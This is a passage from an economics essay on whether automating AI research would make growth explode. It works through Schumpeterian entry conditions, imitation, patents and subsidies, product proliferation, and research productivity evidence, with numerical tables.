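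Ord's result slows the growth in many hyperbolic forecasts, though it may still be fast. When e = 1 and growth is continuous, starting at 3 per cent a year, technology becomes infinite after 33 years. If each round instead takes exactly a year, and the year's growth depends on the technology level at its start, technology reaches about 12 times its initial level after 33 years and more than a million times after 40. The fixed generation time removes the infinity but delays the explosion by only a few years.

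Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. The loops through which AI could improve itself might take seconds (redesigning the software around a model), months (improving how developers train it) or decades (inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips). The shortest loops affect only a small part of the process, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

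If the generation time reaches such a minimum and each round improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, at a higher rate. Ord sketches a path from steady growth at human speed, through a period of acceleration, to steady growth at machine speed and finally a plateau. Until the plateau, this is much like Trammell's third case, in which automation raises growth without making it accelerate for ever.

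Growth stops accelerating in Trammell's model because additional researchers cannot help, and in Ord's because the rounds cannot get any shorter and the gain per round does not rise. The serial depth of experiments connects the two arguments, since it sets a minimum generation time and prevents additional researchers from speeding up the work. But coordination problems can limit the gain per round even if rounds are short, and a long generation time can rule out infinite growth even with perfect coordination.

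Growth at machine speed could still be fast under both arguments. In the earlier example, two rounds a year each bring a gain of 1.5 per cent, so growth is about 3 per cent a year. If machines cut each round to a week and the gain per round stays the same, growth rises to about 117 per cent a year. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

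### Would the limit change the outcome?

AI research might fail to explode even without Trammell's limit, which is one reason to doubt that the limit matters. In the conventional model, if A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, an explosion requires λ/β to exceed one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the corresponding figure at 1.07, with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. In the paper's model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, though the author cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion.

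Trammell accepts that there will be no explosion in his model either if AI algorithms have improved more slowly than the research inputs used to produce them have grown, as long as other inputs such as computing power stay fixed. But if the ratio of these two growth rates is only slightly above one, parallelisation technology (P) matters more. At a ratio of 1.07, P has to rise by a factor of at least 1.91 whenever efficiency doubles, or growth will not accelerate. This is nearly as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. At 2.5, a factor of about 1.32 would be enough. A small shortfall in coordination could therefore prevent an explosion if the central estimate of 1.07 is right, but if returns are much higher, an explosion could happen despite a large shortfall.

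These estimates also assume that technology grows at a constant rate, which automation could change. *Efficiency vs Capability* infers the return to research by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Trammell co-wrote, derives the same ratio from the research equation, but the derivation is exact only under constant growth. The paper describes this as a reasonable benchmark for the past, but unlikely to hold if self-improvement pushes AI off that path. For example, the past ratio could mislead if there is a limit that starts to bind only when researchers become abundant.

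Ord points out that returns measured over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out infinite growth without strong assumptions about the equation, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at every later level of technology. The same applies to any measurement of P. Even if parallelisation technology has kept up so far, it may fall behind later, and if it has lagged, it may catch up.

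A more direct objection is that AI researchers will improve their own coordination. They could write the software that divides up their work, or exchange memories and internal states directly instead of writing to one another. Trammell answers that improving parallelisation technology is itself a research problem, subject to the same constraints as any other. That seems right, but if coordination tools are easy to improve, P will still grow as fast as the number of researchers and the conventional forecast will hold. Direct exchange of internal states would do little to reduce serial depth, however, because a training run would still have to finish before anyone could share its results.

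The past gives only weak support to either side. If a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, as Trammell suspects, then parallelisation technology kept up while US research effort grew by about 4 per cent a year, whereas doubling every ten months means growth of about 130 per cent a year. AI companies offer a closer comparison. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, which is the same pace. But a growing company can borrow methods of organisation from larger ones, and nobody has yet organised a billion researchers.

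The equation also makes the limit sharper than it probably is. Under min(S, P), researchers beyond P contribute nothing. But an additional team might occasionally find something the others had missed, as in the example of testing ever more designs in each round. Progress would then keep rising slowly with the number of researchers, and a forecast would depend on how slowly. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

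## Creative destruction and the reward for innovating

In Schumpeterian models, incentives limit growth, as firms win only temporary leads over their rivals. Aghion and Howitt (2023), in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, see a contradiction in this process. The prospect of profit motivates innovators, but firms that already earn such profits want to use them to block the next innovation.

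AI can make innovation cheaper, but it can also shorten how long an innovation stays profitable. Whether growth rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

### What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose an innovation costs $100 million in research and then earns a profit of $15 million a year. In units of $100 million, the cost k is 1 and the annual profit p is 0.15. The profit ends when rivals introduce a better product, which happens at an annual rate d, or copy the existing one, which happens at an annual rate m. If d is 0.10, a better product arrives every ten years on average.

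Let V be the value of holding the lead. An investor who can earn an interest rate r elsewhere wants a return of r × V a year. The lead brings in p, less the expected loss from displacement, which is (d + m) × V. Setting the two equal gives

r × V = p − (d + m) × V, so V = p/(r + d + m)

If V is greater than k, more firms start research. Better products then arrive sooner, leads get shorter and V falls. If V is less than k, firms give up and V rises again. Entry settles where a lead is worth exactly what it costs:

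k = p/(r + d + m)

Economists call this the free-entry condition. Solving it for d gives the pace of innovation, d = p/k − r − m.

Each innovation raises productivity by a fixed step, so growth is d times the logarithm of the step. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, no copying and a step of 20 per cent, d is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 and growth is 0.10 × ln 1.2, or 1.8 per cent a year. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the cost of an innovation by a fifth, and if it also makes copying easier.

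| | Cost k | Copying m | Better products d | Average lead | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 years | 1.8% |
| Cheaper research | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1375 | 7.3 years | 2.5% |
| Cheaper research, easier copying | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.0775 | 7.3 years | 1.4% |

The last two rows have the same average lead, but growth is nearly twice as high in one as in the other. Free entry fixes the sum of d and m, so each additional product that somebody copies means one fewer that somebody improves. Shorter leads by themselves therefore don't indicate slower growth, because growth also depends on whether better products or copies end those leads.

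Growth stays at 1.8 per cent if m rises just enough to cancel the lower cost. That happens at m = p × (1/0.8 − 1/1) = 0.0375, when imitators take about 27 years on average to copy a product. If they copy faster, AI lowers growth, and if they take less than about 7.3 years on average (m above 0.1375), nobody innovates.

The calculations so far hold the interest rate at 5 per cent. In practice, people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so they ask for a higher interest rate when growth is faster. *Economic Growth Lectures 9 and 10* (Acemoglu, 2016) includes this in its version of the model by letting r rise in proportion to growth. If r rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth, changes in growth are smaller in both directions: cheaper research raises growth to 2.4 per cent instead of 2.5, and adding the copying lowers it to 1.5 instead of 1.4. The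 break-even point doesn't move, because growth there is the same as before, so the interest rate is too.

### A model in which AI might end growth

Better products alone cannot destroy the incentive to innovate. If they arrive so fast that innovating no longer pays, some firms stop, the remaining innovators keep their leads for longer, and innovating pays again. Copying does not correct itself this way in the entry condition, because the rate of copying, m, does not fall when innovators leave.

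This difference helps in judging the most pessimistic result in the literature. In an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy that innovates in two stages. First, people's experience with one general-purpose technology (one with many possible uses, such as electricity) produces the next as an unplanned by-product. Human researchers then look for a product that puts the new technology to use. The firm that finds one gets a patent, research stops, and everybody works in manufacturing until the next general-purpose technology appears.

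AI speeds up only the first stage, the arrival of general-purpose technologies. When these arrive more often, rivals can start work on a replacement product sooner, so each patent is worth less and fewer people do research. Aghion and colleagues conclude that if the arrivals become infinitely fast, human research falls to zero, so no one turns the new technologies into products and growth stops.

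Research becomes less attractive in the model, but under the equations in the appendix it does not fall to zero. A patent holder keeps earning profits after a new general-purpose technology appears, until someone finds a product that uses it, which still takes human research. If people stopped doing research, the current patent holder would never lose its lead, and a lead that long would be well worth paying for. As the wait for new technologies disappears, the condition for research becomes the ordinary one, k = p/(r + d), which gives steady growth.

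In the first example, where k is 1, p is 0.15, r is 0.05 and there is no copying, growth in the two-stage economy peaks at 2.03 per cent, when the wait for a new general-purpose technology averages about four and a half years. If AI cuts the wait to one year, growth falls to 1.90 per cent, and with no wait it is 1.82 per cent. These figures hold research costs fixed, whereas wages adjust in the appendix. So AI can slow growth by speeding up one stage of innovation, but in this example growth falls by only about a tenth.

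Growth would stop if each new general-purpose technology made existing products worthless before anyone had found a replacement. Customers might, for example, refuse to buy a machine they expect to become obsolete soon. The arrival of new technologies would then act like m in the entry condition, ending leads without producing a better product.

Aghion and colleagues add two qualifications. If machines can also do the second stage, growth may again become explosive. If speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody will pay for it once human research on products has stopped, which would prevent the collapse. In a footnote, they allow for the opposite possibility, that advanced AI makes the first stage almost free.

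### More innovations, but smaller ones

Firms may also respond to shorter leads by becoming less ambitious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models innovation as combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is harder, but brings a larger improvement if it works. In the model, AI performs a share of the research tasks and makes distant combinations relatively easier, which encourages firms to attempt them.

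However, a successful distant combination opens up a new field, which attracts other researchers and helps them replace the innovating firm sooner. The firm gives this drawback a weight of d/(r + d), where r is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which better products arrive. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, the weight is 0.67 when a better product arrives every ten years and 0.91 when one arrives every two years. As AI speeds up everyone's research, firms therefore give more weight to the competition that a distant combination would create.

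In the paper's main simulation, firms attempt increasingly distant combinations until AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks, and then choose closer ones. Growth in knowledge keeps rising even then, because innovations become more frequent. A second simulation assumes that distant combinations bring larger gains and open up more opportunities, and that researchers get in each other's way less. Under these assumptions, firms attempt the most distant combinations when AI does about 25 per cent of tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 per cent, after which more automation slows it.

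In the two-stage model of Aghion and colleagues, people abandon research, whereas in this model more firms do research but take smaller steps. Since growth is d times the logarithm of the step, a higher d may not make up for the smaller steps. If d rose from 0.1375 to 0.20 while the step shrank from 20 to 10 per cent, growth would fall from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent.

Bazzichi and colleagues show that the reversal depends on the assumption that distant combinations create more opportunities for others. Without that assumption, automation never makes firms less ambitious. Their simulations show that a slowdown is possible, but the 70 per cent figure comes from parameters they chose and is not an estimate of where the reversal would occur in the real economy.

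### Research that already runs on capital

Trammell and Korinek give a more general argument that automation might not raise growth, based on Schumpeterian models in which capital is already the only research input. Growth stays steady in those models because an innovator's lead over competitors has to last long enough to pay for the research.

Acemoglu's lectures contain a model much like this, in which firms pay for research with ordinary output and employ no researchers. If the output available for research suddenly doubled at the same price, the entry condition would not change, because k, p, r and m would stay the same. The argument therefore holds for more plentiful inputs, since firms could already have bought more research and had chosen not to.

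It doesn't hold for cheaper research. In Acemoglu's formula, growth rises when each unit of research spending produces more innovations, which is the same as a fall in k. Automation itself lowers k, because firms replace researchers with machines only where the machines cost less for the same work. Under the cost formula in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, if AI costs a fifth as much as a person for the same task, automating about 14 per cent of research tasks cuts k from 1 to 0.8. Automating half of them cuts it to 0.45.

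Models with capital as the only input therefore describe an economy after automation and take the cost of research at that point as given. They show that growth in such an economy can be steady, but not that the growth rate is the same as before automation.

More plentiful capital can also lower the cost of research if the price of capital falls. Howitt and Aghion (1998), in *Capital Accumulation and Innovation as Complementary Factors in Long-Run Growth*, added capital to their model of creative destruction and found that subsidizing capital accumulation raises long-run growth. In their model, the pace of technological change depends on capital per worker, adjusted for technology. Plentiful inputs and cheap inputs are distinct in the entry condition, but a boom in chip production would probably make chips both more plentiful and cheaper.

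Trammell and Korinek argue that growth in these models is steady because ever-faster innovation would shrink the expected length of a lead to zero, so firms would stop paying to innovate. But even a very short lead can make innovating worthwhile if innovations are cheap enough. The next table keeps p at 0.15 and r at 0.05, and lowers the cost further.

| Cost k | Average lead without copying | Growth without copying | Average time to copy that brings growth back to 1.8% |
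|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1.8% | – |
| 0.8 | 7.3 years | 2.5% | 27 years |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 4.6% | 6.7 years |
| 0.1 | 8 months | 26% | 9 months |

The entry condition sets no maximum growth rate. If k keeps falling relative to p, growth keeps rising. Growth is steady in Acemoglu's model because he assumes that a given amount of spending achieves proportionately less on a more advanced machine. Research costs and profits then rise together as technology improves, and their ratio stays constant. In effect, research gets harder just fast enough to offset the growing resources of a richer economy.

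So the Schumpeterian reward cannot by itself rule out explosive growth. The reward determines how much firms innovate at a given cost, but whether that cost falls depends on an assumption about research technology. A forecaster who expects AI to make each successive innovation cheaper relative to its profits should expect growth to accelerate in this model too, unless copying speeds up to match.

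### How long leads last

AI may well speed up copying, because a machine that can do research can also study a competitor's product. Aghion and colleagues note that AI could make reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by taking it apart) faster in many industries. They think a little imitation might help in sectors that have hardly any, because a modest threat gives firms a reason to stay ahead. If copying becomes too easy or too quick, it discourages innovation.

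The entry condition leaves out the helpful effect of competition because it describes a newcomer with no existing profits. A firm that already has a product compares its profits if it innovates with its profits if it doesn't. Competition lowers both, but if it lowers profits without innovation more, the firm gains more from innovating. Aghion and Howitt report that British company data fit this account. Firms close to the best technology in their industry innovate more when competition increases, and firms far behind innovate less. Across whole industries, the relationship is an inverted U, with innovation highest at moderate levels of competition.

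Information technology is the closest precedent for a tool that both spreads knowledge and helps competitors. Aghion and colleagues describe work by Salomé Baslandze, who found that computers helped American firms learn from one another but also made it easier for them to take each other's business. She estimates that productivity growth would have accelerated much more without the second effect. Her estimate supports the idea that lost rewards for innovating can be large enough to matter, though productivity growth still accelerated in this case.

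Longer leads do not always encourage innovation, either. Aghion and Howitt discuss a theory that American productivity growth has fallen since 2005 because leading firms became better at keeping their knowledge to themselves, partly through defensive patents. In that model, a lagging firm has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake it, so making imitation harder raises the leader's profits but discourages other firms from trying to catch up. This reverses the role of m in the simple entry condition, where a newcomer can improve on the best product without first learning to make it.

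For AI developers, the reward depends on how quickly rivals can match a new model and how much business they then take. A rival may sell a comparable system or release an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Suppose rivals take six months on average to match a developer's model (m = 2) and better models arrive once a year on average (d = 1). If the developer loses all its profit when a rival matches its model, the lead is worth about 3.9 months of profit at the initial rate. If it instead keeps half its profit until a better model arrives, because customers trust it or have built their software around it, the lead is worth about 7.7 months.

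Test scores can measure how soon a rival has caught up, but not how much profit the original developer then loses. In the main example, with k at 0.8 and m at 0.06, growth is 1.4 per cent if copying ends all profit and 2.0 per cent if innovators keep half. In the second case, AI raises growth despite the easier copying, and the break-even copying time falls from 27 years to 10.

Copying one industry's products can also lower research costs in another. If open-weight models force down the price of AI, this reduces the reward for developing the next model, but every drug company and engineering firm that uses AI in research benefits from a lower k. Quick imitation of AI models could therefore help the whole economy grow even if it hurts the companies that build them. An aggregate model with a single k and a single m cannot represent this effect. A short lead in the AI industry is also weak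 evidence that leads will be short in other industries.

### Restoring the reward

Governments can respond to easier copying in several ways, and the entry condition gives a rough idea of how each would work.

Patents affect m. According to Acemoglu, American patents lasted 14 years under the first federal law in 1790 and have lasted 20 years since 1995. If a patent prevents all copying for 20 years and imitators take over immediately afterwards, growth with k at 0.8 is 2.4 per cent. This is close to the 2.5 per cent under permanent protection, because better products usually end the lead before the patent runs out. With a ten-year patent, growth is 1.7 per cent, and with a five-year patent, nobody innovates.

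That calculation assumes that patents stop copies without stopping improvements. A broad patent can stop both, which lengthens leads by lowering d, and growth falls. Aghion and Howitt find that patent protection works best in combination with competition. Competition reduces a firm's earnings if it doesn't innovate, and a patent raises them if it does. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection might also encourage bolder projects, since firms in their model avoid distant combinations because they fear being replaced quickly.

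Secrecy also slows down imitators, and a firm can use it where patents are hard to enforce. Unlike a patent, it doesn't require the firm to publish how its invention works, so later researchers cannot build on the invention and their costs rise. In the example with k at 0.8 and m at 0.06, secrecy that prevented all copying would raise growth as long as it increased research costs by less than about 47 per cent. A larger increase would reduce growth. An AI company that stops publishing its methods may therefore strengthen its own incentive to innovate and still slow down its industry.

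A subsidy lowers the cost that a firm has to recover, without restricting copying. The government would have to pay about 11 per cent of research costs to bring growth back from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent, and about 24 per cent to raise it to 2.5 per cent. Unlike patents, subsidies do not keep prices high for customers, but taxpayers have to fund them and officials have to decide what counts as research.

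Acemoglu points out that innovation in a Schumpeterian economy can be too fast as well as too slow. An innovator cannot capture all the benefits its product brings to society, which leads to too little research. But part of its profit comes from taking customers from the previous leader, which does not benefit society and can lead to too much research. A government that subsidises research to restore the old growth rate assumes that the old rate was not too high.

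Public research is harder to assess because it can help private innovators or compete with them. Basic science and free research tools lower k and encourage private research, but public laboratories can also develop finished products that replace those of private firms. With k at 0.8 and m at 0.06, private firms introduce 0.0775 better products a year. If public laboratories add 0.03 a year, private leads become shorter and firms cut back to 0.0475, so the total doesn't change.

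This one-for-one displacement is an extreme result that follows from free entry at a constant cost. It ends once private firms have no research left to cut. If copying became so fast that no firm could recover the cost of an innovation, every product from a public laboratory would add fully to growth.

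## Spreading research over more products

The entry condition takes the number of products as given. But firms in a larger economy can also respond to higher profits by launching more products, which spreads research across them. Economists call improving an existing product vertical innovation and introducing a new one horizontal innovation. In Schumpeterian models with product proliferation, horizontal innovation absorbs the extra researchers in a larger economy, so vertical innovation doesn't speed up.

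Suppose an economy has 1,000 products and 100,000 researchers, and each product's annual improvement is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Now suppose the economy doubles in size.

| | Products | Researchers | Researchers per product | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 2% |
| After, with twice the products | 2,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 2% |
| After, with the same products | 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | 4% |

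The additional products still make people better off, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution, θ (theta), which measures how readily buyers switch between products. At θ = 4, a product whose price falls by 1 per cent relative to the others sells about 4 per cent more. Under the usual description of tastes, doubling the number of products multiplies output per person by 2^(1/(θ − 1)), which is about 1.26 at θ = 4, a rise of 26 per cent. Growth is higher while the number of products is rising, then returns to 2 per cent.

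### Why a bigger market need not bring faster improvement

Alwyn Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of ships in the 1930s. Gilfillan noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in different ways. James Watt invented a mechanism to guide the piston rod in his steam engine, and a book from 1901 showed 20 ways of doing the same thing. A larger market can pay for more of these alternatives. If each one needs its own researchers, total research can rise without any of them improving faster.

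In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, each firm makes one product and has to invest in it one period in advance. The cost, measured in labour, is

f × e^(μq)

where q is the quality of the new version divided by that of the best existing one, and f and μ (mu) are constants. Even a product with no improvement (q = 1) costs f × e^μ, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

Making a product 1 per cent better raises the firm's profit before this cost by θ − 1 per cent, because buyers switch to it from other products. It raises the cost by μ × q per cent. The firm goes on improving the product until the two are equal, so

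q = (θ − 1)/μ

Market size does not appear in this equation. A larger market makes a better product more profitable, but it also attracts new firms until each firm only breaks even again. With θ at 4 and μ at 2.14, q is 1.4, which is growth of 2 per cent a year if a period lasts 17 years. Doubling the population doubles the number of products and leaves q unchanged.

A subsidy that refunds a fixed share of every firm's costs also brings in more firms without changing q. Young finds that a subsidy can raise long-run growth if it is larger for larger improvements.

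The exact cancellation depends on his assumptions. If buyers care less about quality when they have more products to choose from, a larger economy grows more slowly. If existing products make it cheaper to introduce new ones, variety grows faster in a larger economy, so the scale effect returns.

### What later models changed

Aghion and Howitt added product proliferation to their model of creative destruction in 1998. In that model, a firm keeps its lead until another firm overtakes it, rather than for a single period. Howitt's *Steady Endogenous Growth with Population and R&D Inputs Growing* (1999) lets the population grow forever, and the numbers of products and researchers grow with it. In Pietro Peretto's models, established firms improve their own products while new firms add new ones.

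These models generally omit Young's exponential costs, so doubling the research effort per product can double the improvement. As a result, growth responds more to policy, but only the steady arrival of new products keeps a larger research force from speeding it up.

The entry of new products can offset even increasing returns to knowledge. *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) models an economy whose returns to firms' knowledge rise as knowledge accumulates, which would normally make growth accelerate. In the model, higher profits attract new products, which reduce each firm's market share and keep its return to further innovation constant.

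In a recent version, *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) build on the idea that newcomers replace products that have become too hard to improve, as digital cameras replaced film cameras. They fit the model to American data, using workplaces as a stand-in for products. Growth is 2 per cent a year, with 0.33 percentage points coming from a growing number of products and 1.67 from better products. If population growth fell from 1 per cent to zero, annual growth would fall only to 1.78 per cent, whereas in the semi-endogenous benchmark it would eventually stop.

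### What automated researchers would do

The simplest prediction is that machines would add products. In Young's model, if machines cut the whole fixed cost of a product, f, by 90 per cent, the economy ends up with ten times as many products and the same long-run growth, but output per person rises by a factor of 2.15. If the new products all arrived within one 17-year period, they would add about 4.5 percentage points to annual growth, and a forecaster could easily mistake the transition for a lasting acceleration.

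But f also covers the cost of making an unimproved product, which automated research need not reduce. If machines cut only the additional cost of improving a product, by 90 per cent, firms improve each product more, the number of products hardly changes, and growth rises from 2 to 4.9 per cent a year. Research effort per product stays constant only if machines make it cheaper to add products as well as to improve them.

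The same comparison matters in the model of Aghion and colleagues. With their chosen parameters, firms improve products at a rate proportional to the cost of inventing a new product divided by the cost of improving an existing one. Cheaper invention attracts more newcomers, which leaves each firm with a smaller market and less reason to improve its product. The next table applies their formula to machines that reduce costs by a fifth.

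| What becomes a fifth cheaper | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% |
| Improving products and inventing new ones | 2.0% |
| Only improving products | 3.1% |
| Only inventing new products | 1.1% |

This is another reason for the "ambiguous" entry in Trammell and Korinek's table, besides the risk that AI makes copying easier. The figures are illustrative, and measured growth of 1.1 per cent would not necessarily be bad, since people would have more products to choose from. Forecasters need to specify which kind of research AI will make cheaper. A system that can turn a customer's request into working software may increase the number of programs more than it improves any one of them.

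### Would fewer products mean faster growth?

If spreading research over more products holds growth back, restricting the number of products should speed it up. Trammell circulated a paper making this objection in 2025, titled *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*, and retitled it *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* in 2026.

In the opening example, output per person depends on the quality of products and, to a lesser extent, on their number. The table shows the effect of dropping some products and moving their researchers to the rest. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

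| Share of products kept | Immediate loss of output | Growth afterwards | Time to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 2% | – |
| 1/2 | 21% | 4% | 12 years |
| 1/10 | 54% | 20% | 4 years |
| 1/100 | 78% | 200% | 9 months |
| 1/1,000 | 90% | 2,000% | 6 weeks |

The loss from dropping products grows slowly with the number dropped, while growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers per product. Larger cuts therefore make up for their losses sooner. Trammell shows that almost all models of this kind, taken literally, allow infinite output in an arbitrarily short time if the range of products shrinks fast enough.

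In his more moderate calculation, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as multiplying everyone's consumption by about 100. In the example, keeping one product in twelve would be worth about as much if people discount the future at 4 per cent a year and care equally about each percentage gain in consumption.

Firms in the models don't concentrate research on existing products because each innovator needs a monopoly to recover its costs, and it gets one by launching a separate product. Somebody would have to limit new products and pay for research on the old ones. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell finds it hard to believe that such a large gain has been available all along, since any country, or even a company or a charity, could have tried this.

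The argument has three premises:

- more researchers per product make products improve much faster
- people will accept enough of the old products in place of the missing ones
- researchers can move from one product to another

Rejecting any of them weakens the conclusion, but some are easier to reject than others.

### How much people value variety

A stronger taste for variety does not help much by itself. With θ at 1.5 instead of 4, dropping half of all products reduces output by 75 per cent, and the economy needs 69 years to make up the loss. Dropping 99 per cent of them reduces output by 99.99 per cent, but growth of 200 per cent a year makes that up in under five years. Small cuts become unattractive, but a large enough cut is still worthwhile, because these tastes always allow more of one product to compensate for less of another.

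Real tastes are probably not like this. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde whose only consumption good is horses. No number of horses would be a good substitute for medicine or books. In Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), each product can provide only limited satisfaction. Anyone with an internet connection can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers still spend money on new books.

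In one formula he uses for this, a person gets 1 − e^(−x) units of satisfaction from x units of a product. One unit each of a thousand products gives about 632 units of satisfaction. A hundred products can never give more than 100, so no rate of growth in them can make up for losing the other 900.

With tastes like these, spreading research thinly could be sensible. Restricting variety might raise measured growth while making people worse off. This seems to be the best available defense of product proliferation, but it makes steady growth harder to explain. As people get enough of the old products, they become willing to give up more and more of them for additional variety. Replying to a reader of his forum post, Trammell says that steady growth then typically requires new products to start out ever less productive, or the number of products to grow more slowly than the population. He considers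 such assumptions rather ad hoc.

Evidence that variety contributes little to growth suggests that people would lose little by giving some of it up, so it doesn't help the defenders. *Product Variety* (2008), a textbook chapter, describes Broda, Greenfield and Weinstein's study of trade among 73 countries. Between 1994 and 2003, new imported varieties accounted for about 0.1 percentage points of the typical developed country's annual productivity growth of roughly 2 per cent. The study leaves out varieties made at home and assumes tastes that make products easy to replace. It also measures the value of adding a few varieties to a large stock, which is weak evidence of how much people would lose if most varieties disappeared.

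### Moving researchers between products

Infinite output requires researchers to switch products instantly, but a specialist in ship engines would need years to become useful in drug development. The number of products also cannot fall below one, whereas in the models it is a continuous quantity that can get arbitrarily close to zero. These objections rule out the most extreme results.

However, an economy could speed up growth without moving anyone if it stopped adding products and assigned each new generation of researchers to the existing ones. If the research force grew by 4 per cent a year, the number of researchers per product would double in about 18 years, and growth in the example would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. Slow retraining delays the gain but does not explain why nobody pursues it.

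A better objection, based on the turnover of products in the model of Aghion and colleagues, is that a fixed set of products eventually couldn't be improved any further. With their parameters, a firm can improve its product for a little over four years on average before it runs out of ideas. Keeping only today's products would therefore be a mistake. But an economy could still have fewer products at any one time and replace each one when it could no longer be improved, as long as researchers could find suitable successors.

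### The way back to a limit on parallel research

The remaining premise is that putting more researchers on each product makes it improve much faster. If it doesn't, research has to spread over more products to be useful at all, and having many products is no longer wasteful. The Schumpeterian explanation then needs something like the hard parallelisability constraint, applied to each product separately.

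Young's model avoids infinite growth in this way, because the labour needed for improvements rises exponentially within a period. But his analysis implies that the market produces too many products and improves them too slowly. In the example with θ at 4 and periods of 17 years, suppose people value the next period half as much as the present one, a discount rate of about 4 per cent a year. The best plan would then keep one product in twenty, use the same total labour for innovation and raise growth from 2 to 6.2 per cent a year. Compared with the market path, output per person would be about a quarter lower in the first period but almost 50 per cent higher in the second.

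Returns diminish after that. Another twentyfold increase in spending per product would raise growth only from 6.2 to 8.8 per cent. Exponential costs therefore make the inefficiency finite, but it remains large with these numbers.

A fixed maximum can remove the gain from dropping products. In the earlier function f(S) = 3% × S/(S + 1), let S now be research effort per product, with a value of 2 today. Dropping half of all products raises growth from 2 to 2.4 per cent, but the 21 per cent loss of output takes about 58 years to make up. With discounting at 4 per cent, neither this cut nor any larger one is worthwhile. If the crowding exponent were instead fixed at one third, its value today under this function, keeping only one product in a hundred would still be worthwhile. Removing the gain therefore requires diminishing returns that become steeper as effort rises.

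On its own, a fixed maximum growth rate explains nearly flat growth only if automation has almost nothing left to add. Combining the two explanations also removes this restriction. If research has been spreading over more products, effort per product may have stayed the same while total effort rose many times over. Growth could then have been flat at 2 per cent even with a maximum of 3 per cent, and machines could still raise growth by concentrating more effort on each product.

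If diminishing returns alone keep growth below 3 per cent, Schumpeterian forces play a weaker role, because product proliferation can explain only the difference between 2 and 3 per cent. That difference is still half of current growth, which is large enough to matter in a forecast.

Aghion and colleagues have added a finite maximum to their model, and they thank Trammell and Jones for pointing out the problem. They set the maximum above the rate at which firms improve products in the market, so it prevents the extreme plans without affecting ordinary growth. They also find that the market outcome is efficient if technological spillovers are left out. That is a large exception, because new products in their model start at a fixed fraction of the average quality of existing ones (87 per cent with their parameters), and growth in quality would stall without this spillover.

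### Could coordinated machines remove the waste?

The alternative is that economies really have been this inefficient, which Trammell considers much less plausible. If they have, machine researchers could bring extremely fast growth by concentrating on a narrow range of products, even if they were no more capable or numerous than the human researchers of generations ago. In the opening example, 100,000 machine researchers working on 100 products instead of 1,000 would raise growth from 2 to 20 per cent.

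Human researchers can leave to start rival firms with products of their own. Trammell points out that AI systems would presumably not be tempted to leave the company that runs them. A company could therefore keep a very large group of them working on the same product without losing any to competitors.

Departing staff have probably not been the main obstacle, however. In the example, a company that put ten times the usual number of researchers on one product would improve it by 20 per cent a year, and its sales would rise by about 70 per cent a year relative to those of an ordinary product. Few companies would ignore such an opportunity just because some employees might leave. Aghion and colleagues assume that a product gets more expensive to improve as it pulls ahead of the average, which would discourage a single company but not a government that could improve many products together.

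Better coordination could also bring a gain that does not depend on reducing variety. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2018) models growth when firms choose among a limited number of research projects without knowing what the others will choose. If 1,000 firms each picked one of 1,000 equally good projects at random, about 368 projects would attract no firms, while others would attract several. A coordinator who assigned one firm to each project would raise the number of projects under way by 58 per cent. This one-time gain would be valuable but far smaller than the tenfold increase in effort per product in the previous example.

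The larger gain also requires the owners of the machines to cooperate. Suppose ten companies each run 10,000 machine researchers, and each company develops its own version of the same 100 products. Even if every group coordinates perfectly and no researcher ever leaves, the economy still has 1,000 products with 100 researchers on each, and growth is still 2 per cent.

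## What the historical record can and cannot settle

All of these explanations predict a flat growth rate alongside a growing research force, so that pattern cannot be used to distinguish between them. Economists have therefore turned to individual products and firms, where the predictions differ more.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues tested whether β is zero. They define research productivity as the growth rate achieved per researcher, g_A/S. They measured progress by transistors per chip, crop yields or lives saved from a disease, depending on the case. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, so the count reflects laboratory equipment as well as people.

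If β were zero and λ one, research productivity would be constant. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that it fell in almost every case examined. In the United States as a whole, research effort was about 23 times as high in the 2000s as in the 1930s, while productivity growth was lower by almost half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41.

These figures also give an estimate of λ/β. When drag and push balance, as in the benchmark, λ/β = g_A/g_S, where g_S is the growth rate of research effort. Jones reports the values of β that the cases imply if λ is one:

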